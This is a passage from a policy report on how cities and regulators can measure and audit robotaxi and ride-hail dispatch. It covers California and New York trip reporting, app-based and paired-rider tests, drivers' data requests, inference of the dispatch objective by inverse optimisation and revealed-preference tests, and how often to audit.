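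Operators can fairly object to outcome rules, because waits depend on the weather, roadworks and rivals' fleets as well as on dispatch, and a company can miss its target despite doing everything reasonable. Under a rule on the algorithm, the company knows in advance exactly what it must do. A city can also apply such a rule before anyone is harmed, which matters when harms are rare and serious. For example, it is better to require the software to keep cars out of an emergency area once it has notice of one than to set an acceptable number of blocked ambulances per year.

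Empty miles and waits are frequent and easy to count, so outcome rules seem the better choice for them, provided the city can defend the number it sets in court. Unequal fares are harder to detect, because two people rarely request the same trip at the same moment, and a rider who pays more because of her habits will probably never find out. Smith and Wansley propose a rule of equal fares for equal trips, which is partly a rule on the algorithm because it limits what the software may take into account. To enforce it, a regulator would need access to the pricing software or a way of sending it matched requests.

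## What outsiders can measure

Without access to the software itself, a city or a researcher has to rely on what the operator reports, what its app displays, or what riders and drivers have recorded. Each kind of evidence covers only part of dispatch:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with a regulator | Trips, total miles, empty miles, incidents | Redacted fields, and the reasons for a change |
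| Public trip records | Fares, waits and sharing, by place and time | People who never got a ride, and often empty driving |
| Emulated app users | Quoted fares and waits in many places at once | Whether the car comes as promised |
| Paired test riders | Whether two kinds of rider get different service | Small differences, and their cause |
| Drivers' own data | Pay, waiting time and the company's share of fares | Drivers who don't take part |
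| Code and logs | What the software optimises and what it did | Effects on people outside the system, such as bus passengers |

### California's robotaxi reports

Companies that carry passengers in driverless cars in California report to the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) every quarter. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, a company with a small pilot service reports the miles each car drives, the miles it drives to pickups, the time it waits between trips and the number of passengers on each trip. Companies in the deployment programme, which can charge fares, must also provide records of individual trips, with ZIP codes and census tracts, and counts of collisions, traffic citations and stops for passengers more than 18 inches from the kerb. Since 2025, pilot services with more than 300 trips a quarter have had to report nearly all of this too.

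The CPUC also added a requirement to report stoppages, in which a car can't continue without remote or in-person help from staff. Stoppages of 30 seconds or more go into monthly totals. If a stoppage lasts two minutes or more, the company must also file a separate record of where the car stopped, how long it stayed, how the company got it moving, and whether it blocked a bus, a cycle lane, a crossing or a fire station. These records could measure a harm that mileage figures miss, but a car that holds up a full bus for 90 seconds appears only in the monthly data.

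The public sees much less than the regulator. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every deployment report since spring 2022. In August 2026 the CPUC still listed all of these claims as under review. The fields stay redacted during review, so a company can keep data from the public for four years without a ruling in its favor. In November 2024 the CPUC postponed a ruling because it was about to add new categories of data and wanted a complete claim first. All pilot reports were public at that time. After the fuller reporting requirements began to apply to pilot services in April 2025, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, claimed confidentiality for parts of those reports too.

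The monthly totals that remain public are enough to calculate empty miles, as Abdelhalim and Hubbard did. The totals also include requests. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025, but a statewide average can hide poor service in some districts. If nine tenths of the requests came from busy districts and Waymo served 99% of those, the same average would mean it served only 64% of requests in the other districts.

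The fields that could settle the question are redacted. Hubbard reports that Waymo's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, but the number of trips in each is blacked out. A listed tract may have hundreds of rides a day or none. Even the size of the fleet is uncertain. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs* warns that companies may redact vehicle IDs, so counting the IDs in the filings gives only a minimum.

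The companies also compile the figures themselves, and they make mistakes. Waymo corrected some early pilot reports that had included miles from testing and staff rides, and later corrected deployment reports that had left out trips by employees' guests. In February 2026, Zoox corrected its passenger counts for two quarters of 2025, along with its fulfilment figures and passenger miles for one of those quarters. Nothing suggests these errors were deliberate, but an outsider with only redacted tables would have had little chance of finding them.

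A company can also choose when to disclose data. A power cut in San Francisco stranded Waymo's cars in December 2025. At a CPUC conference in January, the company would not say how many had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later disclosed stoppage data voluntarily, but in the same filing it still claimed it could withhold that kind of data from its quarterly reports.

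### Trip records for human-driven services

The CPUC has been stricter with Uber and Lyft. In August 2025, its *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* rejected most of their arguments that trip data are private or a trade secret. Their public reports must now give each trip's fare, the census blocks where it began and ended, and the miles driven before the request, on the way to the pickup, and with the passenger. The companies may still redact exact coordinates, drivers' identities and drivers' pay. An earlier draft would have disclosed only ZIP codes for trip locations, and the SFMTA objected that such large areas would make the data much less useful to local government.

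The decision rounds times to the nearest half hour to protect riders, but researchers can still estimate average waits. A ten-minute wait appears as either zero or 30 minutes. If requests are spread evenly over the half hour, a third of ten-minute waits will cross a rounding boundary and appear as 30 minutes, so the average is still ten. With 1,000 trips from a district, the estimate would usually be within a minute of the true average. A researcher could therefore compare districts over a month but learn almost nothing about a single trip, which is roughly what a privacy rule should achieve.

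A decision to publish doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the data. The vote also covered safety reports, but the CPUC had still not released them the following June (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn’t*). In October, a San Francisco transport official was still asking for the data on collisions and assaults (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

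New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission publishes a record of every completed trip with the large ride-hail companies. Each record gives the times of the request, pickup and drop-off, the taxi zones where the trip began and ended, its length, the fare and the driver's pay. It also shows whether the rider agreed to share the car and whether she ended up sharing it with someone who had booked separately. With both facts, a city can tell whether shared trips increased because a discount attracted more willing riders or because the software got better at matching them.

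New York's records are better than California's for measuring waits and the company's share of the fare, but worse for measuring empty driving. New York's trip files don't include the miles between trips or identify the car, so nobody can use them to follow a car from one passenger to the next. Robotaxi riders don't yet benefit from either state's records, because Waymo has no commercial service in New York, and in California it redacts much of what Uber and Lyft must now disclose.

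### Tests through the app

Researchers can collect their own data by writing software that imitates many copies of an app. For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) ran 43 emulated copies of the Uber app for four weeks in downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan. Each copy received the positions of nearby cars, the estimated wait and the surge multiplier. Uber multiplied its usual fare by this number when demand was high. The researchers then tried to predict the multiplier for the next five minutes from supply, demand, waits and current prices, as Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) describe in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*.

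This study would be difficult to repeat now because Uber's prices have become harder to observe. In London, fares now depend on the destination, the chance that the rider or driver will cancel, and factors Uber doesn't disclose. A grid of identical accounts can't show how much a fare depends on who requests the ride. It could still record the wait times a robotaxi company quotes in each district, which would supply some of the figures missing from the Californian filings.

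A quoted wait may also differ from the real one, so some tests need people to take the ride. Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016), in *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, sent riders on nearly 1,500 trips along fixed routes in Seattle and Boston. In Seattle, Black riders waited up to 35% longer than white riders. In Boston, drivers canceled on riders with African American-sounding names more than twice as often as on riders with white-sounding names.

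Robotaxis have no drivers, so discrimination through driver cancellations should disappear. A dispatch system could still treat riders differently based on their addresses or past trips. Testers could check for this by having pairs of riders request the same trip from accounts with different histories. However, two simultaneous requests would compete for the nearest car, and one rider would wait longer even under a neutral system, so the testers would have to randomize who asks first.

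Small differences are expensive to detect. Suppose wait times have a standard deviation of about four minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute gap between two groups' average waits, testers need about 250 rides in each group. At $20 a ride, those 500 rides cost $10,000. Detecting a half-minute gap takes four times as many rides and costs $40,000.

Testing a precise rule can take less work. If the law requires equal fares for equal trips, one well-documented violation is enough to show the company broke it. Finding no violations proves much less. If the software breaks the rule for 1% of pairs of equal trips, 100 tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 tests have a 5% chance.

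The testers also take a legal risk. Le Merrer and colleagues, who mainly discuss French law, note that an outside audit may breach the platform's terms of service, and that auditors without a right to test the system may face prosecution whatever they find. Checking a clear rule gives better evidence in court than modeling how the algorithm seems to behave, but a judge may reject evidence of even a clear violation if the testers had no right to use the personal data involved. A city that wants such tests could write permission for them into an operator's permit.

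No published audit of a robotaxi fleet seems to have used emulated or paired riders. The closest study from 2026 is Abdelhalim's analysis, which relies on the operator's own totals.

### Drivers' records

Drivers can obtain the company's own record of their work, which no test through the app provides. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to study Uber with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The non-profit requested the files of 258 British drivers, who had made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

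In 2023, Uber replaced fares based on time and distance with dynamic pricing, under which the rider's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers could no longer see what riders had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask. The files still contained the fares but had no trip number linking them to payments to drivers, so the researchers matched the two by time.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
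|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a request | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

(The pay figures are adjusted for inflation, cover one year on each side of the change, and don't deduct drivers' costs.)

Uber said that its share was stable, and the average supports this. But the average includes trips on which Uber paid the driver more than the rider paid, and others on which it kept over half the fare. Uber also took a larger share of expensive fares. If a company keeps 20% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 30%, but it keeps £18 of the £50 total, or 36%. This helps explain how the amount Uber kept for each hour of a driver's trips rose by 38% while its average share didn't change.

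Hourly pay fell 14% with waiting time included, but only 3% without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Among the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing began and 21 earned more. Dynamic pricing may not have caused the longer waits. Drivers told the researchers that many new drivers had joined, which would also lengthen waits, and the study had no comparison group without dynamic pricing. The evidence on shares of the fare is stronger because it concerns the pricing itself.

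The researchers could also detect that the rules had changed without knowing what they were. They trained a model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. The model explained 84% of the variation in 2022, but in 2023 it did much worse than guessing the average. It explained 89% in 2024, once it could learn from trips under the new system. The predictions had also failed in 2020, when the pandemic began, so a failure like this doesn't show what caused it.

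Even this evidence depended on Uber. For the year before dynamic pricing, the data field that had recorded fares no longer matched what riders paid, so there are no figures for Uber's share that year. The 258 volunteers were also a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which has a 2 December 2026 deadline for adoption into national law, requires platforms to tell workers the main factors behind automated decisions about them and how much each one matters. A driver should then be able to learn, for example, whether refusing trips leads to fewer offers, as some of the British drivers suspected.

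This method does not work for robotaxis. These laws give people a right to data about themselves, and a driver's file is valuable because it covers a car's whole working day, including the time without passengers. In a robotaxi fleet, that record describes a machine, so the laws give nobody outside the company a right to it. Riders can still request their own data. If thousands of them pooled their files, researchers could compare fares and waiting times but could not see what the cars did between passengers.

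### Access to the system itself

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors of AI systems should have at least black-box access, meaning that they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Anyone with a taxi app has only part of this access. They can choose what ride to request, but the dispatcher's response also depends on where every car and every other rider is at that moment, which an outsider can't hold constant.

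A regulator could require the operator to run a copy of the system on a saved snapshot of the city. Suppose the snapshot contains a request for a $20 trip. An auditor changes only the rider's history, so that she no longer seems to have a car, and runs the system again. If the fare rises to $24, her history caused the increase. The auditor could also simulate an evacuation, or remove half the cars to see which district loses service first. The company would not have to reveal its code for any of these tests.

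Cen and Alur acknowledge that such tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For that, an auditor needs documents, logs and code, including the reward used to train a learned policy. Logs show what happened in service, such as whether a language model's formula or the solver's default dispatched a car. An auditor would also have to check that the code on file is the version in use, since a fleet's software can change by the morning after an inspection.

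### Secrecy, privacy and behaviour under observation

Operators have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Where idle cars wait reveals a company's demand forecast, which a rival could copy for free. In 2022 a California court let Waymo keep parts of its permit application and its emails with the Department of Motor Vehicles secret after an anonymous third party asked to see them (The Next Web, 2022). That person never joined the case, and Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) suggests this was a key reason for the outcome. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a court would weigh the same claim if a city argued for disclosure.

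The CPUC could decide whether robotaxi trip data should be confidential, as it did for Uber and Lyft. It deferred its open questions about robotaxis to a new proceeding. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), the first proposed decision there on how it runs the robotaxi programme, covers exemptions, permits and airports, but not the confidentiality of trip data.

Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold data about robotaxis than about human drivers. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the CPUC that the locations and licence plates of driverless cars could be public because there was no driver to protect. Riders still need some protection, even when the data covers only empty cars. Each empty drive begins where the last passenger got out and often ends where the next one gets in, so a full record would reveal many riders' addresses. A regulator could publish the routes with the first and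 last few hundred metres removed, or publish only the empty miles on each street in each hour. Either would be enough to estimate how much empty cars delay other traffic.

NACTO advises cities without any right to data to ask operators for a map of the service area, the number of cars, miles driven with and without passengers, incidents, and where trips start and end. It expects companies to refuse most of this unless the law requires it, and suggests complaint lines, police records and street video as substitutes. Complaints are a poor guide to unequal service, because people in a district with no cars have nothing to report, while one blocked driveway may produce ten calls. Video is better for counting cars, but only where there are cameras.

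Independent counts like these are also useful because an operator may behave differently when it knows it is being measured. It may give the measured trips or districts better service than the rest, making the results accurate but unrepresentative. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing several sources, including some that the operator neither supplies nor controls. If a company reports few empty miles downtown but street cameras keep recording empty cars there, the city has a reason to ask for the company's logs.

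## Inferring the objective from the system's decisions

Logs record which cars the software sent, but usually not why. An ordinary optimiser starts from an objective and finds the best decision. Inverse optimisation works backwards from given decisions to find an objective, constraints or both that make them optimal or nearly so (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) applies the method to industrial planners, and researchers have also used it on vehicle routing.

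### Bounds on one weight

Suppose a dispatch system chooses between one pooled car and separate cars by minimising

total rider delay in minutes + w × miles driven

The weight w is the number of minutes of delay the software will accept to save a mile. It pools riders when w times the miles saved exceeds the delay added, so every decision puts a bound on w:

| Miles that pooling saves | Minutes of delay it adds | Decision | Bound on w |
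|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 10 | Pool | At least 2.2 |
| 2 | 8 | Separate cars | At most 4 |
| 3 | 9 | Pool | At least 3 |

Three decisions narrow w to between 3 and 4 minutes a mile. At 40 cents a minute, the software treats a mile as costing $1.20 to $1.60. If driving costs the operator 60 cents a mile, the remaining 60 cents to $1.00 reflects something else, possibly traffic.

The decisions determine only the ratio between the two weights. Doubling both would not change the decisions, and setting both to zero would make every plan equally good, so the auditor has to fix one of them. Here delay has a weight of 1.

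Near ties are the most useful decisions. The 4.5-mile case adds nothing once the auditor has seen the 3-mile one, but a choice between saving 2 miles and avoiding 7 minutes of delay would halve the range whichever option the system chose. With access to a test copy of the software, an auditor could create such cases instead of searching the logs for them.

The auditor also has to know what alternatives the software had. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) assumes an observer who knows the limits on an agent's actions but not the agent's objective. In dispatch those limits are hard to reconstruct, because a record of completed trips leaves out the plans the software rejected. The software may have pooled two riders because a third needed the other car, so the auditor should compare plans for the whole batch of requests.

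When a scoring formula has more than two terms, as real ones often do, each decision limits only a combination of weights. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) describes earlier work on cancer therapy that inferred the weights of several medical criteria from a single noisy observation and used them to produce clinically acceptable treatments. The paper's own method uses many noisy observations, which would suit a dispatch log better.

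### A decision that doesn't fit

Suppose the software next pools riders in a way that saves 4 miles but adds 18 minutes. That requires a w of at least 4.5, but the decision to send separate cars requires a w of at most 4, so no fixed w fits all four decisions.

The auditor could look for the w that best fits the decisions. At w = 4.5, the only mistake is the separate-cars decision, which is one minute worse than pooling. No other w gives a smaller total error, and a solver that stops when its time runs out could easily make an error of that size. The auditor could also discard one decision as a fluke, but w would then be between 3 and 4 without the fourth decision, or at least 4.5 without the second.

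Or the formula may be missing something, such as a rule that no rider can lose more than five minutes. If the 8 minutes would all have fallen on one rider, that limit ruled out pooling, so the decision can't be used to estimate w. If the 18 minutes were spread evenly over four riders, and the 10 and 9 minutes were each split evenly between two, all four decisions fit a w of 4.5 or more. An auditor who didn't know about the limit would underestimate the weight the software gives to driving.

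An auditor can explain almost any log by adding enough terms and limits to the proposed objective. The objective should therefore also predict decisions that the auditor didn't use to find it.

### The revealed-preference test

Economists can test whether one fixed objective, under which more of any good is better, could explain a series of choices, without assuming a particular formula for that objective. The test uses the prices of two or more goods and the quantities chosen each time. It rests on a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses it to work out whether a radar is optimising something.

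A fleet's budget is its car time. The goods can be rides in the centre and rides in the outskirts, and the price of a ride is the car minutes it takes. Suppose ten cars have 600 car minutes an hour between them, and both districts have more requests than the cars can serve:

| | Car minutes per ride (centre, outskirts) | Rides given (centre, outskirts) | Car minutes used | Car minutes the other hour's rides would have taken |
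|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 15, 30 | 4, 18 | 600 | 390 |
| Afternoon | 30, 15 | 18, 4 | 600 | 390 |

In the morning, the fleet could have provided the same rides it provided in the afternoon, with 210 car minutes to spare. It chose different rides, so its objective must rank the morning's rides higher. By the same reasoning, its afternoon choice implies that its objective ranks the afternoon's rides higher, and no fixed objective can do both.

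By Afriat's theorem, a set of choices passes the test if and only if there is a number φ and a positive number λ for each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions k and s

φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k × (cost of choice s at k's prices − cost of choice k at k's prices)

Here φ_k is the value of the choice made on occasion k, and λ_k is the value of an extra car minute at that time. If the morning is occasion 1 and the afternoon is occasion 2, the conditions are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −210λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −210λ₂. The left sides sum to zero and the right sides to a negative number, so the conditions have no solution.

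The fleet would have passed if it had given 20 and 10 rides in the morning and 10 and 20 in the afternoon. But each hour's rides would have taken 750 car minutes in the other hour, more than the fleet had. The two choices couldn't have contradicted each other, so passing would be very weak evidence that the fleet had a consistent objective.

Passing even a demanding test proves only that at least one fixed objective fits the system's decisions, and if one fits, so do many others. A fleet that maximises profit can pass as easily as one that minimises traffic. Krishnamurthy therefore calculates the whole set of objectives that fit, which still allows some predictions. If w is between 3 and 4, for instance, the software will accept 5 minutes of delay to save 2 miles and won't accept 9, but it might or might not accept 7.

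A failure proves that no fixed objective of this kind explains the choices under the limits the auditor assumed, but not that the operator lied. The auditor may have missed a limit, such as some of the cars charging in the morning or there being only four requests in the centre. A later version of the theorem, by Forges and Minelli, can handle several limits at once, but the auditor has to know what they are.

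### Noise and learning

Errors in the data can make a consistent system fail. To allow for this, Krishnamurthy calculates the smallest allowance for error that would let the data pass, then compares it with the errors that measurement alone would produce. If measurement would produce errors that large less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that the system has no consistent objective. This limits false alarms to 5%, but it doesn't limit how often inconsistent systems pass, which happens more when the data are noisier. Krishnamurthy also gives a method for adjusting the prices from one round of testing to the next so that fewer inconsistent systems pass.

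The size of a failure matters too. In the ten-car example, the contradiction disappears only if the auditor allows for the fleet wasting 35% of its car time, which is more than ordinary errors in trip times would explain.

Learning also makes the objective harder to infer. If the operator installed new software at noon, the morning and afternoon decisions may each follow a consistent objective, but not the same one, so an auditor should test each version separately. Learned software may also accept a loss now for a gain later, for example by keeping a car free for an airport trip. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer objectives from such sequences of decisions, but in its classical form the analyst has to know how likely each action is to lead to each later situation. For a fleet, the analyst therefore needs a good model of demand.

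An operator could also tamper with the evidence. Krishnamurthy shows that a radar can hide its objective, with only a small loss in performance, by changing its responses so that they barely pass the test. An operator that knew which hours the auditor would examine could try something similar.

### Concern for traffic or a shortage of cars

Suppose the auditor concludes that w is 3.5, meaning the software accepts 3.5 minutes of delay to save a mile. The software may be counting the delay that each mile causes to other traffic. But if a mile takes 3.5 minutes to drive and every car is busy, each extra mile also keeps the next rider waiting 3.5 minutes longer. Software that counts only riders' time, including the next rider's, would then accept the same delay. The two objectives lead to the same decision on every trip, so more data from the same hour won't show which one the software is using.

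The auditor has to change something that matters to only one of them. The table leaves out the operator's own driving costs and assumes that, if traffic is the reason for pooling, the fleet already has enough cars for every request:

| Change | If the software pools to reduce traffic | If it pools because cars are short |
|---|---|---|
| Enough extra cars that some stand idle | Still accepts 3.5 minutes a mile | Stops accepting delay |
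| Fares high enough to leave some cars idle | Still accepts 3.5 minutes a mile | Stops accepting delay |
| A higher penalty for each missed request | No change | Accepts more delay |
| A new charge of 40 cents a mile | Accepts about one minute more | Accepts about one minute more |

Adding cars distinguishes the two explanations because nobody is then waiting for the car that pooling frees. Raising the fare has a similar effect because fewer people book. A penalty for missed requests makes a free car more valuable, but only if there are requests the fleet can't otherwise serve. The charge per mile doesn't distinguish the explanations, but it shows how much money the operator treats a minute as worth.

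The answer may be a mixture. Suppose the software accepts 2 minutes a mile, instead of 3.5, when cars are idle. In that case, the car shortage accounted for 1.5 minutes. The other 2 minutes are worth 80 cents. The operator's own driving cost is 60 cents of that, so traffic can account for at most 20 cents a mile.

The fleet size has to change while the traffic stays the same, which requires a simulator or an operator willing to add or withdraw cars as an experiment. Waiting for a quiet hour doesn't work as well, because at five in the morning cars are idle but the roads are also empty, so software that takes traffic into account would pool less then too.

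Profit is a third possible reason for pooling. To test for it, the auditor could rerun the simulator with the same riders but a different discount for sharing. Software that counts only minutes and miles would make the same matches.

### Paired runs

The clearest way to find out what an objective does is to run the system with and without it. RideSkill, which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, does this in its policy audit. The audit simulates the same hour of demand twice, giving the program the operator's objective in only one run. Both runs use the same random seed, so the same riders appear at the same moments.

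A language model then compares the two runs and classifies the result as the change expected under the objective, an unrelated change, no change, or mixed. The verdict is saved for a person to read and doesn't alter the program.

Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure how the finished system responds to different objectives. These are averages in minutes over five test periods:

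| | No objective | Objective: shorter pickups | Objective: shorter detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Detour delay | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Detour delay roughly halved under both objectives, so an auditor who measured only detours couldn't tell which objective the system had been given. Waiting times are more helpful because they moved in opposite directions, but under the detour objective they had a standard deviation of 0.48 minutes between test periods. The published figures give the spread within each set of runs but not the spread of the differences between matched runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the contrast is.

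An objective can also appear in the code without affecting the system's decisions. Zhao and colleagues check for programs that use the objective to calculate a score for each region but send idle cars to the same regions whatever the objective is. A city that finds a traffic term in an operator's code should therefore ask for a run without it, to see whether the cars go to different places.

The check is quicker if the operator lets the auditor query the scoring formula. RideSkill's program infers an unfamiliar objective by submitting pairs of invented events that differ in one respect, such as a long and a short pickup, and subtracting the results. An auditor could submit two plans that differ only by one mile and find w from the difference in scores, provided the formula is a sum of its terms.

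Zhao and colleagues have the language model audit a program that it designed itself, and a city would want someone independent.

Like the snapshot tests described earlier, paired runs require a copy of the fleet's real software. The auditor also needs a simulator that can replay a whole hour of requests, and control of both the random seed and the objective. Logs alone aren't enough, because they record only what happened under the objective in use. If they include the rejected plans and the forecasts, an auditor can recalculate one decision with a different weight. But a different decision would have left the cars in different places, and the auditor can't tell from the logs what would have happened next.

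### What to test and how often

An auditor can examine only a fraction of a fleet's decisions. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies how a regulator should choose what to examine when an algorithm is too complex to describe in full. In their model, the company follows the regulator's wishes on whatever the regulator measures and its own wishes on everything else. The regulator should therefore measure where its wishes conflict with the company's, rather than what best summarises the algorithm's average behaviour.

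A test of this approach in American consumer lending used a credit score built from more than 500 variables. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. When the regulator set limits using a general summary of the score, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the summary focused on the variables most related to group differences, the gap almost disappeared. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions much worse.

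The reasoning about lending also applies to dispatch. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 decisions the most profitable plan is also the best one for the city. A random sample of 100 would contain only about five decisions in which the two plans differ, and an operator that pursued only profit would appear to serve the city 95% of the time. The auditor should look for the 50 decisions in which the plans differ, for example among empty trips through the centre at rush hour and requests from districts where rides earn little.

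The more tests an audit runs, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm. If a city tests 20 districts for unfair waits and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one fair district will fail. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption, so whoever disputes it must supply the evidence. A city should settle the assumption and the acceptable rate of false alarms before it sees the data.

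How often to audit depends on what a false report is worth. In Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, people report something about themselves, receive a payment based on the report, and pay a penalty if an audit finds it false. Lying stops paying once

chance of an audit > gain from lying ÷ penalty

In one of the paper's examples, lying gains 1 and the penalty is 4, so the threshold is an audit rate of 25%. Above that rate, everyone tells the truth instead of lying, and the auditor's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9.

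Suppose an operator could save $100,000 in mileage charges by understating its empty miles for a quarter, and the penalty if caught, including repayment, is $500,000. The city has to audit more than 20% of reports to make lying unprofitable on average. If it audits 15%, the operator still expects to gain $25,000 by lying. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold to 10%. If audits catch only 80% of false reports, the threshold under the original penalty rises to 25%.

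Das and colleagues also find that an auditor gains nothing by setting audit rates after seeing the reports, if penalties rise no faster than in proportion to payments. However, their model has many people, none of whom can affect the overall pattern of reports. One operator may file every report a city receives, so this result may not hold for robotaxis. The threshold still applies to an operator that cares only about expected profit.

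### Steering without knowing the objective

Sometimes a city can skip the inference. *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) shows how an authority can set tolls, watch how traffic responds and adjust them until total travel time is close to its minimum, without knowing in advance how congestion slows each road. Total travel time can rise and fall irregularly as tolls change, so a search by small adjustments may get stuck at a poor result. The method instead chooses a target traffic pattern, finds tolls that produce it and then improves the target, and it tolerates some noise.

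The method extends to a single company with an unknown objective if the company's best choice changes smoothly with the charge. A single pooling decision flips from no to yes, but a fleet's total mileage over thousands of trips probably changes almost smoothly. The model also assumes that the company responds to each charge as if it were the last. A robotaxi operator might instead cut its mileage sharply after a small charge to persuade the city that it doesn't need a higher one.

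### A design for an audit

This report combines these methods into the following design, which is untested. Suppose an operator tells the city that its software counts each mile driven downtown as three minutes of rider delay because driving there adds to traffic.

1. Turn the claim into a prediction that could fail. At three minutes a mile, the software should accept 5 minutes of delay to save 2 miles, even when cars are idle.
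2. Agree on who has to prove what, and on the acceptable rate of false alarms. If the claim is a condition of the permit, the city could require the operator to prove it. If the city wants to impose a fine, the burden should fall on the city.
3. Collect the plans considered, the limits, the forecasts and the number of idle cars for one version of the software. Concentrate on decisions in which profit and the claim favour different plans.
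4. Calculate the bounds on w. If they conflict, look for missing limits, software updates and shortages of cars before rejecting the claim.
5. List the other explanations, such as a shortage or a profitable fare, and write down what each predicts if the fleet grows or the discount for sharing changes.
6. Run the software in pairs on the same saved hours, changing one thing at a time. Include a run with the traffic term removed.
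7. Compare the simulated fleet with the real one. If the simulator pools 30% of trips and the trip records show 20%, either the simulator is poor or the operator uses different software on the street, and the earlier results don't count until someone has explained the gap.
8. Choose further hours by lot, often enough that cheating doesn't pay, and repeat the audit after every major software update.
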